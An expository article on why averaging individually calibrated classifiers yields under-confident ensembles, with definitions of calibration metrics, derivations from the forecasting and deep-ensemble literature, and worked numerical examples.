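# Why ensembles of individually calibrated models become under-confident, and how to calibrate an ensemble

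## What calibration, confidence and an ensemble are

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that make predictions for the same input, together with a rule, usually a plain average, for combining those predictions into one. People build ensembles mainly because the average tends to make fewer mistakes than a single model does. But the average can be right more often than its probabilities indicate, even when each model is right exactly 80% of the time that it gives an answer a probability of 80%.

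### Members and their average

Most of the research on this effect concerns probabilistic classifiers. Such a model takes an input, say a photograph, and returns a probability for each of K possible classes. A neural network does this in two steps. It computes one real number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

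$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's prediction is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67.

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random initial weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using deep ensembles to estimate uncertainty, with five networks as the default. In its experiments, random initial weights and a random order of the training examples were enough for good results. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, an older technique, made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

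The models in an ensemble are its members. With M members, the ensemble's probability for class k is the mean of theirs:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

Statisticians who combine human experts' opinions call this formula the linear pool, whether the weights are equal or unequal. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of that literature, traces it back to at least 1961. If one member gives the three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Two members that both gave 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would produce the same average. So the average doesn't show the members' disagreement, meaning how far apart their predictions for one input are.

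### Calibration

Suppose a meteorologist forecasts a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow. Tomorrow's weather alone can't show whether 70% was correct. But, as Gupta and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, one can collect all the days for which the meteorologist forecast 70% and count how many were rainy. If it rained on about 70% of those days, and the same holds for every other probability the meteorologist uses, the forecasts are calibrated.

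For K classes, let Y be a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and let p be the vector of predicted probabilities. A classifier is calibrated, in the exact definition that Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use, when

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid p\,] = p$$

The left-hand side is the frequency of each class among all the inputs that received the prediction p.

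Calibration is a different property from accuracy. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster who announces 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the others can also be perfectly calibrated, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. If each forecaster picks the likelier of "rain" and "dry", the second is right on 90% of days and the first on 70%. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) describes two extreme classifiers that are always calibrated. One returns the overall class frequencies for every input, and the other returns the true probabilities for each input.

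With many classes the full condition is very hard to check, because few inputs share the same vector p. Gupta and Ramdas consider it infeasible from about four or five classes on. Researchers therefore mostly test top-label calibration, which concerns only the predicted class. Write $\hat y$ for that class and $\hat p$ for the confidence in it. The condition is then

$$P(\,\hat y \text{ is correct} \mid \hat p\,) = \hat p$$

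*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. A classifier that meets the full condition also meets this one, but the reverse does not hold, because the probabilities of all the other classes may be wrong.

Gupta and Ramdas call this weaker property "confidence calibration" and keep "top-label calibration" for a stricter one, which has to hold separately for each predicted class. The stricter property rules out errors that the weaker one allows. For example, a diagnostic model might name disease 1 for half of the patients and disease 2 for the other half, always with confidence 0.6. If it is right about disease 1 in 20% of cases and about disease 2 in every case, its overall accuracy is 60% and it passes the weaker test, although 0.6 is badly wrong for every patient. Most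 measurements on ensembles nevertheless use the weaker test.

### Over- and under-confidence

A classifier is over-confident at a given confidence level if its accuracy there is lower than its confidence, and under-confident if its accuracy is higher. For example, a classifier that is 80% accurate on predictions made with 0.9 confidence is over-confident at that level, while one that is 90% accurate at 0.8 confidence is under-confident.

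Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which groups predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if top-label calibration is perfect, above it if the model is under-confident, and below it if the model is over-confident. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) plots accuracy minus confidence instead, so the diagonal becomes a flat line at zero and an under-confident model lies above that line. Neither version shows how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

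The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With n predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_S$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

where acc is the accuracy in a bin and conf the average confidence. The absolute value removes the direction of the error. Here are three invented classifiers, each of which makes half of its predictions with confidence 0.7 and half with confidence 0.9:

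| Classifier | Accuracy at 0.7 | Accuracy at 0.9 | ECE | Accuracy minus confidence, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-confident | 80% | 96% | 0.08 | +0.08 |
| Over-confident | 60% | 84% | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Mixed | 80% | 84% | 0.08 | +0.02 |

All three have the same ECE, but the remedy for one would harm another. This is a serious limitation of ECE for work on ensembles, because averaging lowers confidence, which may raise or lower the ECE depending on the members' calibration before averaging.

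The last column of the table shows a signed version of the ECE, computed without the absolute value. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) proposes using it alongside the ordinary ECE. It equals the overall accuracy minus the average confidence, so it doesn't depend on the bins. Errors of opposite sign can partly cancel, as they do in the bottom row. This seldom mattered in the paper's experiments, because most models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all their predictions.

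Gupta and Ramdas report the common view that binning makes the ECE too low, which happens when gaps of opposite sign fall into the same bin and cancel out. Berta and colleagues stress that the ECE can also be too high, because with limited data, chance differences between accuracy and confidence count as error. Small differences in ECE, or comparisons between values from different binning schemes, therefore deserve little weight.

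### Scores that reward both properties

Two other measures avoid bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened, and the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For a single case with correct class y,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(\mathbf{1}\{y=k\} - p_k\bigr)^2, \qquad \mathrm{NLL} = -\log p_y$$

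where $\mathbf{1}\{y=k\}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. One averages both over all cases, and lower is better. Conventions differ between papers (Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide the Brier score by K, and Guo and colleagues write the NLL as a sum), so absolute values do not always compare.

Both are strictly proper scoring rules. That means that the expected score is best if the prediction equals the true probabilities, and only then. For two classes the proof takes one line. If the true probability of rain is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

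$$2(p-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)$$

and p affects only the square, which vanishes at p = q. A forecast of 0.8 where the truth is 0.9 scores 0.20 in place of the attainable 0.18. In NLL, with natural logarithms, it scores 0.362 in place of 0.325. Too little confidence costs something, just as too much does.

The same split works for whole sets of predictions. Let C = E[Y | p] be the class frequencies that actually go with a prediction p. The average score is then the sum of a calibration error, which measures the distance between p and C, and a refinement error, which measures how much uncertainty remains in C itself. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, set out the terms for both rules:

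| Score | Calibration error: average of | Refinement error: average of |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | $\sum_k (p_k - C_k)^2$ | $\sum_k C_k(1 - C_k)$ |
| NLL | $\sum_k C_k \log (C_k / p_k)$ | $-\sum_k C_k \log C_k$ |

The two forecasters above both have a calibration error of zero, but they differ in refinement. The one who announces 30% every day has a Brier score of 0.42 and an NLL of 0.61, while the other has 0.18 and 0.33. If the better forecaster were under-confident and announced 80% and 20% where 90% and 10% would be correct, the ECE would rise from 0 to 0.10, but the Brier score would rise only to 0.20, still less than half the constant forecaster's. Choosing by ECE alone would then favor the constant forecaster.

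Researchers still make that mistake. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examines a published method that replaces each predicted probability with the frequency observed in its bin, class by class, without making the results sum to one. Across seven image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the method cut the calibration part of the Brier score to about a seventh of its original value. But it also lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0% and more than doubled the total Brier score. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

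### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a calibration method for neural networks, corrects confidence and leaves accuracy alone. It divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.67. A temperature of 2 turns them into 1, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 0.51. A temperature of 0.5 turns them into 4, 2 and 0, which raises it to 0.87. The order of the classes stays the same in both cases, so the classifier's predictions and accuracy do not change. To choose T, one keeps the network fixed and searches for the value with the lowest NLL on held-out data, which are examples not used in training.

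Temperature scaling can be applied directly to probabilities. Raising each $p_k$ to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results is equivalent to dividing the logits by T. This matters for ensembles because an average of probabilities doesn't come with logits. The timid forecaster's 80% should be 90%, which means odds of 4 to 1 should be 9 to 1, so $4^{1/T} = 9$ and T is about 0.63. The same temperature changes 20% to 10%.

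Tuning a single parameter, the temperature, can greatly reduce an individual network's calibration error. Guo and colleagues lowered the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% this way. The network had been over-confident, so it needed a temperature above 1.

### Why the effect escaped notice

Neural networks at that time were usually over-confident, and Guo and colleagues offer an explanation. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, further training can still lower its NLL on those examples by raising its confidence. The extra confidence is unjustified on new examples, where the network makes more mistakes.

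Deep ensembles appeared in the same years and were made of these over-confident networks. Averaging reduced the over-confidence, so the ensembles were better calibrated than their members, and many readers concluded that ensembles are well calibrated by nature. Rahaman and Thiery traced this belief to the use of over-confident members. They found that averaging makes predictions less confident whatever the members are like, so it improves calibration when the members are over-confident and usually worsens it when they are already calibrated or under-confident.

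In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) cite Stephen Hora's 2004 proof that if two different forecasts of a continuous quantity are each calibrated, any mixture that gives weight to both is uncalibrated. They also explain that such mixtures, called linear pools, had done so well in practice because pooling tends to widen forecasts, and the individual forecasts had often been too narrow.

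Some newer networks are under-confident even before they are averaged. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this in *Beyond Overconfidence* when they tested several recent image classifiers on ordinary test images. This is not true of every current network. Models that go through their training data many times, including most fine-tuned ones, are still often miscalibrated, as Berta and colleagues noted in their work on early stopping. But the older expectation that an ensemble will be better calibrated than its members persists. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) built ensembles of a hundred well-calibrated networks to forecast El Niño. The ensembles had a worse ECE than almost all of their members, a result McAfee and Barnes described as surprising and contrary to the consensus.

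## Why averaging calibrated probabilities understates confidence

An ensemble of two members predicting one yes-or-no event is enough to produce the effect that surprised McAfee and Barnes. The members do not have to be neural networks.

### Two signals about one event

In a simple example, an event happens half of the time, and two signals about it are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Member 1 receives only the first signal and member 2 only the second. Each member gives the event a probability of 0.8 if its signal points to the event and 0.2 otherwise. Both are calibrated, because the event happens in 80% of the cases where a member gives 0.8 and in 20% of the cases where it gives 0.2.

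Now suppose that both members give 0.8. If the event is going to happen, both signals point to it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is not, both signals have to be wrong, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The two possibilities were equally likely at the start, so the chance of the event is

$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

But the average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. The full list of cases is short:

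| Members' probabilities | Share of cases | Average | True chance of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 and 0.2, in either order | 32% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The average is correct when the members contradict each other, but it understates confidence when they agree. The second signal is then further evidence for the same conclusion, so the right probability lies outside the range of the members' probabilities, and an average cannot fall outside that range.

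If a coin toss settles ties, the ensemble is right 80% of the time (0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80), the same as each member. But its average confidence is only 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.70.

More members make the gap larger. Suppose there are five independent signals of the same kind. If all five members give 0.8, the average is 0.8 but the true chance is 0.999. If four give 0.8 and one gives 0.2, the average is 0.68 and the true chance is 0.98. If three give 0.8 and two give 0.2, the average is 0.56 and the true chance is 0.80, because two pairs of opposite signals cancel and one signal remains.

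Gneiting and Ranjan use an example in which the probabilities can take any value. In one version, an event happens if the sum of three independent, standard normal quantities is positive. Member 1 receives the first quantity, member 2 receives the second, and neither receives the third. Each gives the correct probability based on the quantity it received. If the first two quantities both equal 1, both members give 0.76, while someone who had both quantities would give 0.98. If the first is 1 and the second is 0, the members give 0.76 and 0.50, which average to 0.63, while the correct probability based on both quantities is 0.84.

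### A score with a sign

For problems with two classes, Rahaman and Thiery use a score that, unlike the ECE, has a sign. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be the predicted probability. Their "Deviation from Calibration" score is

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr]$$

The first term is the squared error, which is half of the two-class Brier score defined earlier. The second term is the squared error expected if the event has probability p, since $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. A negative score therefore means that the predictions were more accurate than their probabilities implied, so they were under-confident, and a positive score means that they were over-confident.

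Because Y is either 0 or 1, $Y^2 = Y$, and the expression inside the brackets simplifies:

$$(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = Y - 2pY + p^2 - p + p^2 = (1-2p)(Y-p)$$

If the classifier is calibrated, the average of Y among all cases with the same p is p, so Y − p averages to zero within each such group. The factor 1 − 2p is constant within the group, so the product (Y − p)(1 − 2p) also averages to zero, and DC(p) = 0.

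The factored form also connects the score to confidence and accuracy. Write c for the confidence, which is the larger of p and 1 − p, and a for the accuracy of the predictions made at that p. Then

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(2c-1)(a-c)\bigr]$$

This is confidence minus accuracy, with a weight that grows from 0 at a confidence of 0.5 to 1 at a confidence of 1. A score of zero therefore does not prove calibration, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel and predictions of exactly 0.5 have no influence. For example, a classifier that always gives 0.5 to an event that happens 90% of the time has a DC score of zero.

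The argument above requires only calibration in the usual sense, which quite different classifiers can satisfy at the same time. Rahaman and Thiery's article could mislead readers on this point because it describes a calibrated classifier as one that gives the true probability for every input. Any two classifiers that met this stronger condition would be identical, so averaging them would change nothing.

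### What averaging does to the score

Let the average be $\bar p = \sum_i w_i p_i$, with weights that are not negative and sum to one. Written out, the score is

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y - p - 2pY + 2p^2\bigr]$$

For the terms Y, −p and −2pY, inserting the average gives the same result as inserting each member and averaging afterwards. Only the squared term behaves differently, and therefore

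$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{DC}(p_i) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i w_i p_i^2 - \bar p^{\,2}\Bigr]$$

The expression in the last brackets is the variance of the members' probabilities for one input. To express it through pairs of members, expand the squared differences:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j (p_i - p_j)^2 = \sum_i w_i p_i^2 - 2\bar p^{\,2} + \sum_j w_j p_j^2 = 2\Bigl(\sum_i w_i p_i^2 - \bar p^{\,2}\Bigr)$$

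Substituting this gives Rahaman and Thiery's identity:

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{DC}(p_i) - \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i - p_j)^2\bigr]$$

The first sum is zero when every member is calibrated. The second sum, which measures disagreement, is never negative, and it is positive whenever two members with nonzero weight differ on a nonzero share of the inputs. In that case, the average of calibrated members has a negative score, so it is under-confident and therefore not calibrated.

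In the two-signal example, the members' probabilities differ by 0.6 in 32% of cases, so the expected squared difference is 0.32 × 0.36 = 0.1152. The pair appears twice in the double sum, each time with a weight of ¼, so the score is −0.0576. Calculating the score directly gives the same result. In the 68% of cases where the members agree, confidence is 0.8 and accuracy is 0.941, which contributes −0.68 × 0.6 × 0.141 = −0.0576, and the ties contribute nothing. With M such members, the score is −0.1152 × (1 − 1/M). Five members give −0.092, and the score never falls below −0.1152, so a small ensemble already has most of the possible loss.

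The identity also applies to uncalibrated members. Over-confident members have positive scores, and the identity subtracts their disagreement from those scores. If the members in the example gave 0.94 and 0.06 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, each would be over-confident but their average would be calibrated.

### Which members, and which weights

If both members receive the same signal, they always agree, and their average of 0.8 is correct. If their signals partly overlap, the average is under-confident, but less so than with independent signals. Suppose member 2 receives a copy of the first signal half of the time and a signal of its own otherwise, with no indication of which. When both members report 0.8, the correct probability is then 0.86, and the score is −0.029, half its value for independent signals.

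Averaging can understate confidence even when the members have no independent evidence to add up. If member 2 receives no signal and always gives 0.5, it is still calibrated, since the event happens half of the time. When member 1 gives 0.8, the average is 0.65, although the true chance is still 0.8. The average is wrong because member 2 pulls it towards 0.5 despite having no information. The score is −0.045, not much better than with two informative members.

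The members do need to use different information. If two members each gave the correct probability conditional on both outputs, their outputs would be equal. So when two calibrated members give different probabilities, at least one is missing information contained in the other's output. This applies to deep ensembles too, even though their members train on the same data and receive the same input, because networks with different initial weights can extract different features from the same photograph. The identity depends only on whether their outputs differ.

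Changing the weights does not fix the average. With a weight of 0.9 on member 1 and 0.1 on member 2, the average of 0.8 and 0.8 is still 0.8. When the members contradict each other, the average becomes 0.74 or 0.26, although the true chance is 0.5. This over-confidence offsets part of the under-confidence elsewhere, so the DC score improves from −0.058 to −0.021, but the squared error rises from 0.131 to 0.150. The score reaches zero only when one member has all the weight or, in a larger ensemble, when all the weight falls on members that always agree.

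The argument assumes that the weights are fixed in advance. If they vary with the input, the members' scores may not drop out of the identity. Even then, no choice of weights can make the average of 0.8 and 0.8 equal 0.94.

### Why higher entropy is not enough

Rahaman and Thiery first explain the effect with entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is largest when all the classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. Entropy is concave, so for any number of classes, the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the members' entropies. In the two-signal example, entropy rises from 0.500 for the members to 0.562 for their average. This explains why an average tends to be less certain than its members.

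Entropy depends only on the predictions, while calibration also depends on what happens, so an average with higher entropy is not necessarily under-confident. For example, a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day, which Gneiting and Ranjan would call a climatological forecast, has high entropy but is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days. Establishing under-confidence requires comparing the stated uncertainty with the actual errors, as the DC score does.

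### Under-confident on average, over-confident in places

The DC score is an average over all predictions, and a negative value is compatible with serious over-confidence at some probability levels. This happens easily with rare events. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that each of two members relies on a different test. Each member gives a probability of 0.3 to the fifth of patients whose test is positive and 0.05 to everyone else. Both are calibrated (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1). If the tests err independently, among the sick and among the healthy, the average does as follows:

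| Members' probabilities | Share of patients | Average | True chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 and 0.05, in either order | 28.4% | 0.175 | 0.169 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 65.8% | 0.05 | 0.024 |

For the patients with two positive tests, the ensemble predicts "no disease" with a confidence of 0.70, but it is right about only 38% of them. So it is badly over-confident about the patients who most need attention, and slightly under-confident about most of the others. The DC score is −0.009, the value the identity gives.

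In this example, the ensemble never predicts the disease, so its accuracy is 90%, the same as its average confidence. The DC score is negative only because it gives more weight to predictions made with high confidence. A negative DC score therefore does not mean that accuracy exceeds average confidence. Whether accuracy is higher also depends on how accurate the ensemble is compared with its members.

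### The result in forecasting theory

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are not concentrated enough. They concluded that an average needs recalibration even when every individual forecast is calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery applied this result to neural networks ten years later.

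Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem concerns forecasts of a yes-or-no event. "Calibrated" means the same as in the derivation above, "distinct" means that the forecasts differ with positive probability, and "non-trivial" means that no single forecast gets all the weight. The theorem does not require the forecasters to have independent evidence. Rahaman and Thiery's identity yields the same conclusion in a few lines and also gives the size of the deviation.

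Gneiting and Ranjan later extended the theorem to forecasts of any numerical quantity. Their proof uses the probability a forecast gave to values up to the one that occurred, with a random adjustment where the forecast puts a lump of probability on a single value. For a calibrated forecast, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. For an average of forecasts, it is the average of the members' probabilities. Unless those are perfectly correlated, their average has a variance below 1/12, which indicates that the combined distribution is too wide.

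This version does not require full calibration. It requires that the weights be positive, that every two forecasts differ with positive probability, and that each forecast's numbers have a variance of 1/12 and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The proof also shows that if every member is too wide in this sense, every weighted average of them is too.

In a 2011 version of the same article, Gneiting and Ranjan prove that if distinct forecasts are each correct given their own information, an average that puts positive weight on each of them can never be the correct forecast given all of them together. They credit Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, who published the result for yes-or-no events in 1995. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* reaches a similar conclusion about point predictions based on different information: their average is "almost never" efficient, meaning that it hardly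 ever uses all the information in the predictions.

Ideally, one would combine the members' evidence rather than their probabilities. But Dawid and colleagues considered this almost always impossible with human experts, who may have too much data to share, may have to keep it confidential, or may be unable to say what their opinion is based on.

### Twice the disagreement

For numerical forecasts judged by squared error, *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2021) found that the averaged forecast's stated variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement between the members' means. This result assumes only that each member's stated variance is right on average.

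Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, generalized this to a whole family of scoring rules, the kernel scores. One starts from a function L(x, y) that measures how different two outcomes are and that satisfies a technical condition. The score of a forecast F when y happens is

$$S(F, y) = \mathbb{E}\,L(X, y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,L(X, X')$$

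where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. If L is 1 for two different classes and 0 for the same class, S is half of the Brier score as defined earlier, for any number of classes.

Krüger calls a forecast realistic if its average score equals the average score that its own probabilities imply, and under-confident if the actual score is lower, which means better. With two classes and the Brier score, the difference between the two is exactly the DC score. Realistic is a weaker condition than calibrated. The classifier that gives 0.5 every time to an event with a frequency of 90% is realistic. Krüger's result is that if all the members are realistic and the weights are fixed, the average is under-confident by 2E[D], where

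$$D = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, d(F_i, F_j)$$

and d measures how far apart two forecasts are. For the Brier score, d is half the sum of the squared differences between their class probabilities. The two three-class predictions from the first section, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, are 0.16 apart, so D is ¼ × 0.16 = 0.04. If realistic members disagreed by that much on every input, the average would be under-confident by 0.08.

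The factor of two arises because disagreement acts on both sides of the comparison. It raises the uncertainty that the average states, and it also lowers the error that the average actually makes. Both changes show in the two-signal example:

| | Each member | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, actual | 0.160 | 0.131 |
| Squared error, implied by the probabilities | 0.160 | 0.189 |
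| NLL, actual | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| NLL, implied by the probabilities | 0.500 | 0.562 |

For squared error, the actual figure falls by 0.029 and the implied figure rises by 0.029. For NLL, the actual figure falls by 0.071 and the implied figure rises by 0.062. As Krüger notes, the logarithmic score behind NLL is not a kernel score, because its associated distance changes when the two forecasts are swapped. The simple formula for the size of the effect does not hold for NLL, but the direction does, because the average's NLL is never higher than the members' average NLL and its entropy is never lower than their average entropy.

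The table also shows why under-confidence is a poor reason to give up averaging, because the disagreement that makes the average under-confident also makes it better than its members. Krüger proves that equal weights are the best fixed weights if all members score equally well and every pair is equally far apart. In a simulation with three equally good forecasters, equal weights produced both the most under-confident average possible and the best expected score.

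Krüger also tested combined forecasts on real data, with mixed results. For each of four exchange rates against the US dollar, he averaged ten forecasts based on different lengths of past data. With equal weights, the averages were significantly under-confident for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, but not for the euro or the yen. For US inflation, an average of a survey-based forecast and a statistical model was not significantly under-confident or over-confident. He tested only the combined forecasts, so the results cannot separate the effect of disagreement from errors that the individual forecasts already had.

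In the inflation data, disagreement also varied greatly over time. For forecasts of the current quarter, it typically made up 7% of the averaged forecast's stated uncertainty, but this rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2020, when the survey's participants had information about the pandemic that the statistical model lacked.

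## When the ensemble is more accurate than its members

Wu and Gales argue that if the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are on average, the ensemble must be under-confident on average. Their argument works for any number of classes. It compares the ensemble's accuracy directly with its average confidence, which the DC score cannot do because it gives some predictions more weight than others.

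### The argument

The ensemble's confidence is the mean of the probabilities that the members give to the class the ensemble chooses. Some members may prefer another class. Write $\hat y_E$ for the ensemble's choice and $\hat y_m$ for the choice of member m. Since $\hat y_m$ is the class that member m considers most probable,

$$p^{(m)}_{\hat y_E} \le p^{(m)}_{\hat y_m}$$

Averaging both sides over the members shows that the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the members' mean confidence in their own choices. This holds for every input, whether or not the members are calibrated.

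The ensemble's confidence equals its members' mean confidence if every member predicts the same class, even if their probabilities differ. Suppose two members give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. Their mean confidence is 0.8, and the ensemble's averaged probability of rain is also 0.8. If the second member instead gives rain a probability of 0.3, its confidence in "dry" is 0.7, so the mean confidence is still 0.8, but the ensemble's probability of rain falls to 0.6.

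The next premise is that each member's average confidence over the whole dataset equals its accuracy. Wu and Gales call this global top-label calibration. Any member that is top-label calibrated in the usual sense has this property, because if accuracy matches confidence at every confidence level, the averages also match.

Now let $\mathrm{conf}_E$ and $\mathrm{acc}_E$ be the ensemble's average confidence and accuracy, and let a bar mark the mean over the members. If the ensemble is more accurate than its members are on average, then

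$$\mathrm{conf}_E \;\le\; \overline{\mathrm{conf}} \;=\; \overline{\mathrm{acc}} \;<\; \mathrm{acc}_E$$

Equivalently, by Wu and Gales's Proposition 1, if the members and the ensemble are all globally top-label calibrated, the ensemble is no more accurate than its members are on average. So when an ensemble of calibrated members is more accurate than they are on average, its averaged prediction is not calibrated. This also holds for a weighted average, as long as the members' mean accuracy uses the same weights.

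### Where the gap comes from

The inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. Adding and subtracting the members' means gives an exact account:

$$\mathrm{acc}_E - \mathrm{conf}_E = \underbrace{(\mathrm{acc}_E - \overline{\mathrm{acc}})}_{\text{accuracy gain}} + \underbrace{(\overline{\mathrm{acc}} - \overline{\mathrm{conf}})}_{\text{members' own gap}} + \underbrace{(\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \mathrm{conf}_E)}_{\text{confidence lost to disagreement}}$$

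The lost confidence is never negative, by Wu and Gales's inequality. If the members are calibrated, their own gap is zero. The accuracy gain can be positive or negative.

In the earlier example of two independent signals that are each right 80% of the time, the ensemble's accuracy is 0.8 if a coin toss settles ties, and its average confidence is 0.704. The ensemble is no more accurate than its members, so the whole gap of 0.096 comes from disagreement.

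With a third signal of the same kind, all three members agree in 52% of cases, and the average then has a confidence of 0.8. In the other 48%, two members outvote one, and the confidence is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. The average confidence is 0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.704, the same as with two members. But the majority is right in 89.6% of cases, so the gap doubles to 0.192, and half of it comes from the accuracy gain. Further members widen it:

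| Members | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | From accuracy gain | From disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.704 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.704 | 0.192 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.896 | 0.689 | 0.207 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.689 | 0.253 | 0.142 | 0.111 |
| Limit for very many | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.120 |

Accuracy rises only when the number of members becomes odd, because an even number allows ties. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) reports that Condorcet noticed this in 1785, when he studied whether larger juries reach better verdicts.

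The gap can also come entirely from the accuracy gain. In the earlier example, one member has an 80% signal and the other always gives 0.5. Their mean accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.65, and the ensemble's confidence is also 0.65. But the ensemble is right 80% of the time, the same as its better member, so the gap is 0.15.

So the relevant comparison is with the members' mean accuracy, which is easier to beat than the best member's. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of five language models answered questions by vote. The average member got 65.5% of the questions right, while the answer with the most votes was right 78.1% of the time. The best member, chosen using a separate half of the questions, reached 84.7%. The groups voted rather than averaging probabilities, but an average of calibrated members with the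 same accuracy gain would be under-confident by at least 12.6 percentage points.

### Members that are not calibrated

If the members are over-confident, their own gap is negative and offsets the other two parts. But Rahaman and Thiery found that networks trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images and their labels, are typically under-confident, and that averaging makes them more so.

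McAfee and Barnes's El Niño ensembles were most under-confident in forecasts for the next few months. Their members were already slightly under-confident at that range, probably because each network had to learn to forecast all of the next 24 months at once. The ensembles were still under-confident when McAfee and Barnes trained separate networks for separate forecast ranges.

Over-confidence cannot always close the gap. If the three members with independent signals each had 100% confidence in their predictions, each member's gap would be −0.20. But disagreement would lower the ensemble's average confidence by 0.16 instead of 0.096, and the accuracy gain would still be 0.096. With an average confidence of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.896, the ensemble would be under-confident even though its members were as over-confident as possible. Real networks tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves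 a smaller gap to close.

### When averaging does not raise accuracy

The argument assumes that averaging improves accuracy, which is not guaranteed. Mattei and Garreau prove that adding a member to a plain average never worsens its expected NLL or Brier score if the members are equally good in expectation. The proof relies on the convexity of these scores, and the error rate is not convex. They show that, under certain conditions, adding members eventually lowers the error rate on inputs where the average of very many members would choose the correct class, and raises it on the others.

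They illustrated this with a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions. Their ensemble consisted of copies of the network, each with different randomly chosen units switched off. As they added copies, NLL fell steadily, while accuracy over the whole test set showed no clear trend.

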